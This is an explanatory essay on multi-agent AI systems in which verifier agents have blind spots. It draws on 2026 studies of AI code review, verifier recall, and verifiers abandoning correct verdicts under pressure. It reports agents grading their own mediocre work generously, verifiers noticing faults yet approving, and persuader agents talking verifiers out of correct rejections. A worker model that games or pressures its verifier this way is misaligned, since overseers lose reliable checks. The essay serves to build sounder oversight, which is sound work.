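# Designing multi-agent systems in which every participant, including the verifier, has blind spots

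## What does it mean to assume that every participant has blind spots?

A multi-agent system divides a task among AI agents, which are AI models that take actions over several steps, such as running code or sending messages. In many of these systems, one agent does the work and another judges whether it is good enough. Some add a third agent to settle disagreements between the other two. People have long worked this way, with editors reading reporters' copy and auditors going through accountants' books. But editors and auditors also make mistakes, and some of their mistakes recur. The design problem is how to build a system that works tolerably well when no participant, including the checkers, catches every error.

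### A refund that pays twice

Suppose an online shop's payment provider sometimes fails to reply to refund requests, and some customers never get their money. An engineer asks an AI agent to fix the problem, and the agent changes the shop's software to resend any refund request that gets no reply within ten seconds. But sometimes the provider has already paid the refund and only its reply was lost, so the customer is paid twice when the software resends the request.

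The *worker* is the agent that writes the change. Another agent, the *verifier*, reads the change and either approves it or sends it back. Studies often call this participant a judge, a monitor or an auditor. If the worker disputes the verdict, an *arbiter* decides. The engineer is responsible for the result, so she gets the call if the shop pays out double refunds. A *checker* is any participant or procedure that can stop an error, which includes the verifier, the arbiter, the automated tests that run before the change goes live, and the engineer if she reads the change.

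Here the worker wrote the tests along with the change, and they pass. In them, the simulated provider either pays and replies or does neither, so they don't cover a payment without a reply. The verifier sees familiar-looking retry code and passing tests, and approves the change. This is a *false accept*, in which a checker approves a faulty output. The opposite mistake is a *false reject*, or false alarm, in which the verifier sends back a sound change, perhaps because it applies a company rule that the shop dropped last year.

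*Recall* is the share of real faults that a checker catches. Suppose the verifier reviews a hundred changes, twenty of them faulty, with these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Verifier approves | Verifier sends back |
|---|---|---|
| 80 sound changes | 72 | 8 (false rejects) |
| 20 faulty changes | 5 (false accepts) | 15 |

The verifier's recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. The engineer should check which five faults it missed. They may be slips, meaning that the verifier has a one in four chance of overlooking any fault on each reading and might well catch it on another. If so, she can have the verifier review the approved changes again, and on average only one or two of the five will remain.

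Or all five may be double payments, which the verifier misses every time because the way it reads code never leads it to consider that a reply could be lost after the money has moved. That is a *blind spot*, a kind of error that a participant systematically fails to notice. Rereading the code, even ten times, leaves all five in place. Most real cases presumably lie somewhere between the two extremes (a verifier might miss a certain kind of fault nine times in ten), but a recall of 75% is compatible with either one. A blind spot doesn't require bad intent, and the verifier in this example has one even though it is honest and does its best.

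### Consulting a verifier and relying on one

One way to design a multi-agent system with a verifier is to assume that the verifier knows the answer and only has to be consulted. This can be called the trusted-verifier assumption. The designer then has to make sure the consultation happens, by sending every change to the verifier, keeping the verifier separate from the worker, and letting nothing through without approval.

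*Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 6* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes three ways to check an agent's work. The agent can check its own work, which is fast but leaves it blind to its own mistakes. A separate verifier can check it, which Meiklejohn says "Catches blind spots the author can't see". Or the designer can add a gate that the work must pass before it can proceed. Meiklejohn ranks the gate strongest because it blocks work, while the other two checks only advise.

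Much of this is right, because a second reader does notice things that the writer missed, and nobody can skip a gate when they're busy. But making the verdict binding doesn't make it more accurate, and the double-refund change passes a blocking verifier as easily as an advisory one. Meiklejohn allows for part of this by ranking a separate verifier that only rereads text below one that runs the code or looks at a screenshot of the result. This ranking implies that verifiers differ in what they can notice.

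The other assumption is that the verifier has blind spots too. Early evidence for it came from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, who studied seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and classified the failures. They classed 21.3% as verification failures, in which the system stopped too early, checked too little or not at all, or checked incorrectly. One of the frameworks, ChatDev, simulates a software company with agents in different roles, including a code reviewer. It produced correct programs on a third of the programming tasks.

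These systems ran on models such as GPT-4o, far weaker than those of late 2026, so the failure rates are out of date. The conjecture Cemri and colleagues drew from them, that stronger models alone would not remove such failures, has held up better. They reasoned that organisations made up of capable people also fail when their structure is flawed.

Under the fallible-verifier assumption, an approval is evidence that a change is sound, but not proof. In the invented example, 20% of the changes were faulty before review, compared with 5 of the 77 that the verifier approved, or about 6.5%. That improvement makes the review worth doing, but how far the engineer should rely on an approval also depends on how often the worker is wrong. If 40 of the worker's 100 changes had been faulty, a verifier with the same error rates would have approved 10 faulty changes and 54 sound ones, so nearly 16% of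 its approvals would have been mistaken.

Blind spots make this worse in a way that the averages don't show. Suppose the five misses are all double payments, and the hundred changes contained no others. Before review, 5% of changes had that fault. Among approved changes, 6.5% do, because the verifier rejected other changes but none of these. An approved change is therefore slightly more likely to have that fault than an unreviewed one.

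If the verifier can fail too, the designer also has to make sure that someone or something can notice when each role fails. False rejects mostly get noticed without extra design. The worker objects and the arbiter reviews the dispute. If the arbiter gets it wrong, the engineer will still notice that her change is missing and ask why.

A false accept draws no such attention. The worker and the verifier agree, so nobody calls the arbiter. The engineer sees an approved change and has no particular reason to open it. Some customers will report the extra money, but others will keep it. The first person placed to notice may be the bookkeeper who compares refunds with returned goods at the end of the month. She knows nothing about code, but she can catch the failure because it shows up in something she looks at. Designers who expect the verifier to fail arrange for that comparison beforehand, perhaps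 daily and by machine, which they would have no reason to do if they trusted the verifier.

The assumption also applies to the arbiter and the engineer. An arbiter that habitually sides with the more confident party will keep doing so until someone reviews a sample of settled disputes. An engineer who has to approve forty changes before lunch can miss errors too.

### How common it is for AI to check AI

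Software has the best public records of this because so much of the work passes through GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. A person or an agent proposes a change by opening a pull request, which others can review before someone merges it into the project. More than 40% of the pull requests opened in September 2026, or 110 million, began with an AI agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

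AI now also reviews code. In March 2026, GitHub reported in *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* that its AI assistant Copilot was doing more than one in five code reviews on the site, and that over 12,000 organisations ran it automatically on every pull request. In August, GitHub (2026) extended automatic Copilot reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent, so the worker and the verifier can now be the same product.

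The AI product that reviews a code change is often the one that wrote it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) searched public GitHub records for changes that identifiable AI agents had both written and reviewed. Of 2.8 million agent-written pull requests, 248,641 (8.8%) had at least one AI review. The same product wrote and reviewed 208,145 of these, and a different product reviewed 45,269 (some had both kinds of review). The practice is very new. They found fewer than a hundred cases in the first quarter of 2025 and over 57,000 same-product cases in the third.

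A human may also have reviewed some of the changes in these counts. The split shows only roughly how closely related the worker and verifier are, because a shared product does not always mean a shared model. That relationship matters if related models tend to make the same mistakes.

AI review is more common in better-known projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. About 61% had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed 59% of the rest, humans alone 10%, and both 31%, so roughly 35% of all the pull requests had an AI review and 16% had a human one.

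The human figure could be too low, because people sometimes read a change and merge it without leaving a comment. It could also be too high, because more than a quarter of the human comments that Duma and colleagues classified were instructions to an AI agent, and their category of human review could include remarks as short as "thanks". They caution against treating review counts as a measure of human oversight.

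Surveys cover some of what the public records omit. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a poll of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools. In the poll, 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote, and 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it merges. But 58% said that they understand the intent of such code without following every detail, and 11% said that they mostly check whether it runs and passes its tests. Reviewers in either group would probably approve the double-refund change, because its intent is fine and its tests pass.

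The engineer is still accountable for the code. Kerner also reported whom respondents held accountable for how a change behaves when one AI agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Almost half (48%) said the person who requested the change, and 14% said the person who approved it.

The same poll suggests that organisations mostly watch for false rejects. Among respondents, 74% always or usually have a human verify what an AI review tool flags, which is a good way to find false rejects. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, where false accepts turn up.

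GitHub has a milder version of the same imbalance. In live use, it judges Copilot's reviews by developers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions to comments, and by whether developers resolve the flagged issues before merging. Both measures depend on Copilot having flagged something, so in the 29% of reviews where it makes no comment, neither can distinguish a clean change from a missed fault. Doing so requires changes whose faults are already known, and GitHub does test against such a set internally. *ReviewBench* (Zhou and Carderera de Diego, 2026) describes an open benchmark with known answers for AI code reviewers, which GitHub staff published in October 2026.

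AI review may not give people more time to look for what it misses. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is a correlation, and the teams with the worst backlogs may have been the most eager to adopt the tools.

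The habit has spread beyond software. Woollacott (2026), in *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs*, reported research by the firm GWI showing that some business leaders in the United Kingdom use one AI to fact-check another. More than half (56%) had made a major decision based on an AI-generated insight that later proved wrong or misleading.

### The endless chain

Requiring that every role have someone able to notice its failures seems to create an endless chain of checkers. If the verifier needs a checker, so does that checker, and so does whoever checks them. The shop would keep adding checkers and never issue a refund. A designer might conclude that the chain has to stop somewhere and may as well stop at a verifier that everyone agrees to trust. The objection is fair, but there are several kinds of answers to it, some of them older than AI agents.

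## How much do verifiers miss when nobody is pressing them?

How much the endless chain matters depends on how much the first verifier misses. Studies from 2026 report miss rates as low as one fault in a hundred and as high as four in five, in both cases with nobody arguing with the verifier or trying to fool it. A team could reasonably stop at a verifier with the lower rate, but would be foolish to stop at one with the higher rate.

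### A gate that flagged nothing

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined a deployed AI agent that takes food and drink orders by chat for brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches the menu, fills a cart and places the order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. A program generated test conversations for a Singapore coffee brand, in English and Mandarin, covering situations such as large groups, dietary restrictions and cancellations. An AI verifier scored each conversation, and an automated gate passed or failed it.

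To find out what these checks missed, human reviewers read the full transcripts, including the agent's tool calls. In one batch they identified nine problems that recurred across conversations, of which the automated checks had caught two. With so few problems, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, and the gate had flagged none of the conversations.

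The result was zero because the gate did not read the verifier's output. The verifier scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about any suspected bug. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. In a set of 220 conversations, the verifier noted suspected bugs in 125, and the gate passed all 220.

The zero therefore measures the gate, and tells us little about what the verifier could notice. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the verifier often noticed the defects and that the system discarded its observations. They are probably right about many cases, but they sorted the notes by keyword and didn't match each note with a defect that humans had confirmed. Two annotators who read a sample of 80 conversations without seeing the verifier's notes together found defects in 16 (20%). The verifier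 had written notes on 57% of the conversations in the larger set, and a gate that acted on every note would have stopped all of those conversations. Unless the humans missed most of the defects, many of the notes were false alarms.

### Why agreement with human ratings hid the misses

Developers commonly validate a verifier by measuring how often it agrees with human raters, but a verifier that catches nothing can score well on this measure. Of the 80 conversations, one annotator flagged 15 and the other flagged 9, and the two agreed on 72, or 90%. A verifier that approved everything would have agreed with the second annotator on 71, or 89%, almost as often as the first annotator did.

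Faults are rare in most work, so an agreement score mostly counts sound outputs that both parties passed. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, was 0.61 for the two annotators and would be 0 for a gate that approves everything. But kappa mixes misses with false alarms, so a designer who wants to know about misses has to measure recall. Some agreement tests also measure only whether a verifier picks the better of two answers, which it can do well without noticing a fault that both answers share.

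A verifier's consistency is no better a guide to its accuracy. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated airline and retail customers. An AI verifier that judged the episodes repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of episodes.

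The disagreements look more like blind spots than slips, because the verdicts hardly changed from one reading to the next. Even if every change had been a correction, more than 40% of the episodes would have remained in dispute.

In 11 of the episodes, the agent made a database change that the rules forbade. The verifier passed at least 10 of them, and a stronger verifier passed 6. A simple check caught all 11 by comparing whether a change was due with whether one had occurred.

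### Recall of 99% on economics papers

The high figure comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026). The two economists had used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, too many to check by hand, and wanted to know whether AI could check them. They wrote a codebook called CRED (Classification of Research Errors and Defects), which lists the kinds of error such a paper can contain, and then built a benchmark to measure what share of those errors a verifier finds.

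The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, missed around 70% of the errors. By February 2026, about a year later, the best models missed one in six. In July 2026, OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol missed only 1%. The lowest price at which a verifier could find half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

The 99% applies to papers that contain a single error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that recall drops when a paper contains several, although they hadn't yet run every new model on such papers. They also found that the verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable to use for deciding which papers a human could safely skip.

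A verifier with high recall can also raise any number of false alarms, since one that flagged every sentence would catch every error. *Precision* is the share of a verifier's flags that point to real faults. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether flags were valid, but the flags came from an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the best recall when they chose it. Their precision result therefore doesn't apply to the model that reached 99%.

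Precision also depends on how much of the work is faulty, so a figure from one workplace would not apply well to another. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, planted 416 errors in records of AI agents working with simulated hospital data and had six openly available models judge the records. If 5% of the agents' runs were faulty, 63% of the best verifier's warnings would point to real errors. If 1% were faulty, only 25% of the same verifier's warnings would.

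### What could reconcile the two results

Stronger models explain part of the gap. On CRED, which keeps the task roughly constant, recall more than tripled in about eighteen months. A better model might well have written better notes about the coffee orders too, but the gate would still not have used them, so improving the verifier alone could not have raised its recall above zero.

The two studies also differ in who decided what counts as an error. CRED measures whether a verifier finds errors of the types in its codebook, which Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott acknowledge is incomplete and expect to revise. The people who read the coffee conversations could write down whatever struck them as wrong, and half of the 30 recurring problems they eventually confirmed fell outside all three of the verifier's scoring categories. A comparable gap in CRED's codebook would not lower its recall figures,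 because they don't count missed errors of other types.

Natural errors may also be harder to find than planted ones. If a paper is known to contain exactly one error, somebody almost certainly planted it, and people can only plant errors they have thought of. Whoever made a natural error has already missed it, and so have the referees if the work was published. A verifier may miss it for the same reasons.

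A test of natural errors points that way. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) carries the abstract of a study by Alexis Akira Toda, who gave several AI models four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. No model located a true error without substantial human guidance, even though some might have seen the corrections in training. But four papers are a very small sample, and checking a proof is different from checking a policy evaluation. The result may also already be out of date, because the abstract appeared in June 2026, a month before the first model reached 99% on CRED.

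Planted errors can still be hard to find. Ghafouri's verifiers saw the full record of each run, and on average they caught 99% of the cases in which a dose or measurement had the wrong unit and 98% of those in which the agent had used another patient's record. They caught only 49% of the cases in which an agent reported a value that contradicted the hospital data. The average over all the errors was 84%, so a hospital that looked only at that figure would miss this weakness.

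These results suggest that a strong model of late 2026 misses very little when it has the whole document and has been told what to look for. They give much less reason to be confident that it will catch errors nobody thought to list. A verifier whose instructions mention lost replies would probably catch the double refund, but whoever writes those instructions has to think of lost replies first.

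### How ordinary misses happen

MAST, the failure taxonomy of Cemri and colleagues, lists missing checks and incorrect checks separately, and the refund change suffers from both. Incorrect checks still matter with newer models. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents carrying out investigations and found that incorrect verification distinguished failed runs from successful ones better than any other type of failure. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. The corresponding figures were 83% and 43% for a second model, and 94% and 50% for a third. Some of the gap is true by definition, because an agent that finishes with a wrong answer has usually accepted a wrong answer. The label doesn't explain why the check went wrong, but the newer studies are more helpful on that.

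**The rubric has no category for the fault.** In the coffee study, the verifier wrote 114 notes describing a problem with the cart or order confirmation, and filed 113 of them under brand voice, its loosest category. In one test scenario, a customer with items in the cart mentions that they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway. The system logged this under brand voice too, where anyone looking for safety problems would be unlikely to find it.

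Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and connecting them to the gate. They predict that new categories alone would mostly improve the labels, and that to catch more defects the verifier would have to compare the state of the cart and the order across the whole conversation. They haven't tested this prediction, and it is slightly at odds with their own data, in which the great majority of the notes already concern carts and confirmations.

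**The verifier checks form instead of purpose.** Cemri and colleagues describe a case in which ChatDev, the simulated software company, wrote a chess program and checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) compared AI verifiers with human experts on model-written code comments and found the verifiers more reliable when an error was explicit and visible on the surface, which would not be the case for a retry that looks like every other retry.

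**The verifier is lenient toward work like its own.** In a March 2026 engineering post, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic reported that agents asked to evaluate their own work praised it confidently even when it was plainly mediocre, especially in visual design, where no test can settle whether the work is good. Rajasekaran therefore assigned building and evaluation to separate agents. A generator built an application, and an evaluator clicked through it in a browser as a user would and graded it against written criteria. If any grade fell below a threshold, the work went back to the generator with detailed criticism.

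Separating the roles didn't remove the leniency, because the evaluator was also a language model and tended to grade the output of language models generously. But making a separate evaluator sceptical proved much easier than making the generator critical of its own work. Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for verdicts that seemed wrong, and rewrote its instructions. After several rounds, its grading became reasonable, though it still missed bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

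Rajasekaran also gave the full system and a single agent the same request, for a program for making simple video games. Games made with the full system's program could be played, while those from the single agent's didn't respond to the controls, but the full system cost more than twenty times as much. Each was run only once, and the full system also had a planning agent and took much longer, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the evaluator. With a newer model, Rajasekaran found the evaluator unnecessary on tasks the generator could do reliably alone, but still useful on harder ones. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything.

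It isn't clear how much of this leniency is favouritism. Rajasekaran didn't report how the evaluator graded comparable work by humans, so it may have graded all work generously. Ghafouri's verifiers caught a share of errors ten percentage points lower when checking agents from their own model family, but the difference disappeared after an adjustment for the types of error. The verifiers that read the code comments erred in the opposite direction, reporting more errors than the human experts did. A designer therefore has to check a new verifier for both leniency and excessive strictness.

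**A verifier may find a fault and still approve the work.** Rajasekaran wrote that "out of the box, Claude is a poor QA [quality assurance] agent." In early runs, the evaluator identified real problems, reasoned that they didn't matter much, and approved the work. In a review of 40 verdicts that had declared a run safe, Ghafouri found nine in which the verifier's explanation acknowledged that the agent's reported value contradicted the hospital record. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a taxonomy that builds on MAST, calls this kind of failure "detection without consequence".

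Such misses seem the easiest to prevent, because the verifier has already found the problem. A designer can have it list its findings first, then use a fixed rule to reject the work if the list includes any contradiction. That rule would have turned Ghafouri's nine approvals into rejections. If it had been applied to every suspected bug in the coffee study, it would also have stopped 125 of the 220 conversations, and someone would have had to work out which of them should have been stopped.

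## Why do verifiers give up correct verdicts when challenged?

A verifier can also find a fault, reject the work and then change its mind. Suppose the shop's verifier does notice that a lost reply could lead to a second refund, and sends the change back. The worker objects that the tests pass and that everybody writes retry code this way. The verifier then approves the change, even though it had already seen the tests and other programmers' habits don't affect what happens when a reply is lost.

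The worker's objection is an example of *pressure*, which is anything that pushes a verifier toward a verdict without bearing on whether that verdict is right. Repeated objections, claimed authority and claimed consensus are all forms of pressure. Researchers usually call giving in to pressure *sycophancy*.

### Stable when asked again, unstable when challenged

*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 judging tasks. The models judged, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was safe, whether a passage was toxic and whether an AI had written a text. Each kind of judgement had a yes-or-no version and a five-point-scale version.

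The researchers recorded each verifier's first verdict and then ran three kinds of test. In the first, they only asked again, by repeating the question, adding a string of random characters to the instructions, or swapping the order of two opposing arguments. In the second, they challenged the verdict once, and in the third, they kept challenging it for ten turns. Most challenges followed a script, but in one version another model read the conversation and wrote a new objection each time.

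Asking again changed only 2–9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Challenges changed many more, as these averages over the nine models show. On the five-point scale, a verdict generally counted as changed only if its score moved by at least two points.

| Challenge | Yes-or-no, 1 turn | Yes-or-no, 10 turns | Five-point, 1 turn | Five-point, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 14% | 27% | 0.5% | 12% |
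| A counterargument | 19% | 24% | 6% | 10% |
| An expert disagrees | 22% | 26% | 6% | 13% |
| Three reviewers disagree | 32% | 44% | 22% | 40% |
| All four in rotation | 22% | 37% | 9% | 24% |
| Adaptive persuader | 31% | 55% | 10% | 45% |

The study's headline figures are higher. Scripted pushback changed 25–71% of verdicts and the adaptive persuader changed 62–91%, depending on the task. The first range matches the results for the three dissenting reviewers on yes-or-no tasks, so milder scripts changed fewer verdicts. The second range counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. A single persuader seems to have changed about half of the verdicts by the tenth turn.

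Claimed consensus was the most effective opening challenge, and repeating it word for word worked better than rotating through all four scripts. But the consensus message quoted three arguments, while the counterargument and expert-opinion messages each contained one, so the additional arguments may explain some of its effect. Attributing a counterargument to an expert made it only very slightly more effective.

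A designer who tests verifiers only by asking again could choose one that gives up its verdicts under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest of the nine models when asked again, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure, which made it the fourth easiest to persuade. Grok-4.1 Reasoning was the least steady when asked again but kept the most verdicts under sustained pressure, about 81% on average.

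These rates probably overstate how often an ordinary verdict would change, because the items were selected to be ones on which verifiers were likely to be uncertain. In one yes-or-no safety task repeated with an unfiltered sample, claimed consensus changed 16% of verdicts instead of 29%, but the adaptive persuader still changed about 70%.

The study also used each model's default settings, which left reasoning off for the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The three models that reasoned before answering kept the most verdicts. Differences between developers may not fully explain this, because the reasoning version of Grok-4.1 kept 81% of its verdicts and the non-reasoning version kept about 65%. The study did not cover code review or mathematics, and it had no human reviewers for comparison.

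Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that the AI product reviewing a code change is often the one that wrote it, which raises the question of whether a model is especially good at persuading itself. When Claude 4.6 Opus acted as the persuader, it changed 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of those from other developers' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed only 19% of its own. These differences may have little to do with whether a model was persuading itself, because Opus was fairly easy for any persuader to sway and Grok-4.1 Reasoning was hard.

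### Why most changes were for the worse

On the datasets with known answers, 56–63% of verdict changes under scripted challenges moved away from the truth, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. Only three of the 60 combinations of dataset, scale and challenge showed significantly more corrections than new errors.

An older experiment shows that verifiers can give up many correct verdicts and still have some ability to tell good objections from bad ones. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better of two chatbot answers and then argued for the other one. The models changed 1% of their choices when asked again and 49% when challenged. They were a little more likely to give up choices that human raters disagreed with (54%) than choices the raters agreed with (45%).

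However, most of their first choices were right, with about 68 of every 100 matching the human raters. Giving up 45% of those 68 loses about 31 correct verdicts, while giving up 54% of the other 32 fixes about 17. Nearly two thirds of the changes are therefore harmful, even though wrong verdicts were more likely to change than right ones. The more accurate a verifier's first verdicts are, the more harm indiscriminate challenges do.

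A designer also can't protect correct verdicts by asking the verifier how confident it is. Dutta and Moharir's verifiers reported confidence of at least 70 out of 100 on every verdict, including those they later reversed.

### The same argument in a different setting

Models that give in so easily in conversation are often quite good at comparing two answers. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) examined this contrast in eight models, using multiple-choice questions on subjects such as medicine and logic. The tested model disagreed with another model on every question, and the questions were chosen so that it was right about half the time. It was then shown the other model's full argument in one of two ways. In the conversational version, the argument came as a user's reply to the tested model's answer. In the side-by-side version, the tested model saw both answers at once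 and picked the more accurate one.

On average, the models adopted the opposing answer 56% of the time in conversation and 44% in the side-by-side comparison. Llama 3.3 70B gave up 80% of its correct answers in conversation and 43% in the comparison. GPT-4.1 gave up 24% and 13%. Only GPT-4o mini gave up more correct answers in the comparison than in conversation.

Wording had an even larger effect. A user who wrote "The answer should be C" and gave no reasons persuaded the model 85% of the time. The same answer, also without reasons but in the neutral language of an evaluation, persuaded it 24% of the time. Some models may have treated the blunt version as an instruction, which would make their compliance more reasonable, but a worker can phrase an objection that way too.

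In every version, the models gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones. The gap was widest in the side-by-side version, at about 25 percentage points, compared with 17 for the blunt assertion. Kim and Khashabi therefore advise anyone correcting a model to start a new session and present the dispute as an evaluation.

### Agents that give in to one another

Pressure on a verifier can also come from agents other than the worker. In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. Designers use it hoping that the agents will settle on the answer with the best argument.

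Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven models from different providers judge whether pieces of AI-written code were correct, first alone and then after seeing the others' verdicts and extracts of their reasoning. On the 291 pieces that all seven judged in every round, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round of debate, but accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. When a model changed its verdict, it moved toward the majority 96% of the time. One verifier that had correctly caught a bug withdrew its objection on the grounds that most reviewers had approved the code.

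The debate also removed dissent that could have prompted a human to check the panel's wrong verdicts. Before the debate, the majority was wrong on 24 pieces, and at least one verifier dissented on 16 of them. After three rounds, the majority was wrong on 22 pieces, and all 22 verdicts were unanimous.

Arbiters are susceptible too. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested an arbiter that chose between debaters' answers. When one of two debaters started out right and the other wrong, the arbiter settled on a wrong answer in 36–46% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from picking one of the original answers at random. Arbiters that echoed the debaters more also made more errors, but not knowing the answer may well lead an arbiter to do both. Instructing the arbiter to be more agreeable or more combative made little difference to accuracy.

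Deference explains only part of this. Shu found that asking each verifier to take a second careful look, without showing it anyone else's verdict, produced about 80% of the increase in unanimity. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, similarly found that GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers to disputed questions when they had no information about their peers. But peers did influence the direction of the changes. When Shu showed the verifiers random verdicts in place of real ones, 90% of the changes moved toward the side the random verdicts favoured.

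### What might cause it

The usual explanation is that developers train models partly on human ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hong and colleagues which found that alignment tuning, the stage of training that uses these ratings, increases sycophancy in conversation. That evidence concerns assistants, and none of the verifier experiments described here compared the same model before and after alignment tuning, so the explanation is plausible but untested for verifiers.

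Models may also treat an objection as evidence that they are wrong. This is sensible in ordinary conversation, because people seldom object to things they believe are right, and someone who keeps objecting may know something. It works poorly for a verifier when the worker gains from objecting, because the worker may then object even to verdicts it believes are right.

Some results suggest that verifiers react more to being questioned than to what the questioner wants. In *Jagged Judges*, asking "Are you sure?" ten times changed about twice as many yes-or-no verdicts as asking once, although the question contains no information. In one version of Dutta and Moharir's experiment, the challenge included a recommendation for one of the two answers, regardless of which the verifier had chosen. About 19% of choices changed, and roughly as many moved away from the recommended answer as toward it.

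A direct test would be to tell the verifier that the worker contests every rejection, then see whether the verifier still gives up correct verdicts. None of these studies reports running this test.

Arguments can sway assistants more than persistence alone. Nogueira and colleagues held five-turn conversations with 13 assistants about contested topics such as the death penalty. The assistants sided with whatever view the user held on a median of 50% of topics when the user kept asking for the assistant's opinion, and on 79% when the user argued a case instead. Both kinds of conversation were equally long, so length doesn't explain the difference.

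Verifiers are also unsure of some verdicts from the start. In *Jagged Judges*, the verdicts most likely to change were those on which the nine models had disagreed before any challenge. But uncertainty can't explain every change either, because claimed consensus still changed 27% of verdicts on yes-or-no safety items where all the human annotators had agreed.

Of these causes, only the effect of the setting has been tested directly, by Kim and Khashabi, and it is also the easiest for a designer to control. Asking for accuracy is unlikely to be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that telling debating agents they would earn a payoff only for correct answers did not significantly reduce how often they abandoned correct answers.

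### How to hear an appeal

A designer could refuse all appeals, but verifiers do reject sound work. Whether hearing appeals improves matters depends on how many of the contested verdicts are wrong. Let *w* be that share, *c* the chance that an appeal corrects a wrong verdict, and *l* the chance that it overturns a right one. Appeals produce more corrections than new errors only if

*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *l*, which is the same as *w* > *l* / (*c* + *l*).

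In Kim and Khashabi's conversations, *c* averaged 66% and *l* averaged 45%, so more than 40% of the contested verdicts would have to be wrong. With side-by-side presentation, *c* was 56% and *l* was 31%, which lowers the threshold to about 36%.

The shop's verifier sent back 23 changes, of which 8 were sound, so 35% of its rejections were wrong. If the worker contested all 23 in conversation, the verifier would then approve about five of the sound changes and seven of the faulty ones. If the two positions were presented side by side instead, it would approve about four or five of each. Neither result is attractive, since a double refund probably costs the shop more than a delayed change. The reversal rates behind these estimates come from multiple-choice questions and 2025 models, so they are only illustrative, but they suggest that a good procedure has to help the verifier distinguish sound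 changes from faulty ones on appeal and discourage appeals against correct verdicts.

The procedure starts with the verifier recording its verdict and reasons before it has any contact with the worker or other verifiers. Nobody edits that record later, so if the verdict changes, the engineer can see what it changed from and why. If there are several verifiers, the record also preserves their initial disagreements, which Shu's panel lost after one round.

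The worker may then appeal once, by identifying something specific that the verifier got wrong or didn't consider, in a form that someone else can check. For example, the worker can submit a test for the verifier to run or point to a line of code that it overlooked. Repeating the original case or claiming that other reviewers approve isn't enough. Suppose the worker cites the payment provider's documentation to show that the provider ignores a second request with the same reference number. If the change reuses that number, the customer can't be paid twice and the rejection was a mistake. If the worker can show only that the tests pass, the appeal fails.

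One appeal is enough because the adaptive persuader in *Jagged Judges* grew more successful throughout all ten turns. A capable worker can always write another argument, even when it can't find any new facts.

Dutta and Moharir propose a similar requirement, that a verifier must name a substantive error before it changes a verdict, but they haven't tested it. *The Consistency Illusion* (2026) provides indirect support from debates in which agents had to give a named ground for each claim. On one set of questions, agents gave an answer with no identifiable reasoning in 5% of cases in ordinary debates, compared with 0.3% under this rule. This shows that the rule reduces empty agreement, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate.

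Finally, the appeal goes to a verifier that has taken no part in the conversation. It sees the change, the original objection and the worker's evidence, but not who wrote each one or which came first. Hiding this information removes any claim to seniority or consensus. The request shouldn't mention an appeal or ask for a second look, because Shu's experiment suggests that a second look alone can unsettle verdicts.

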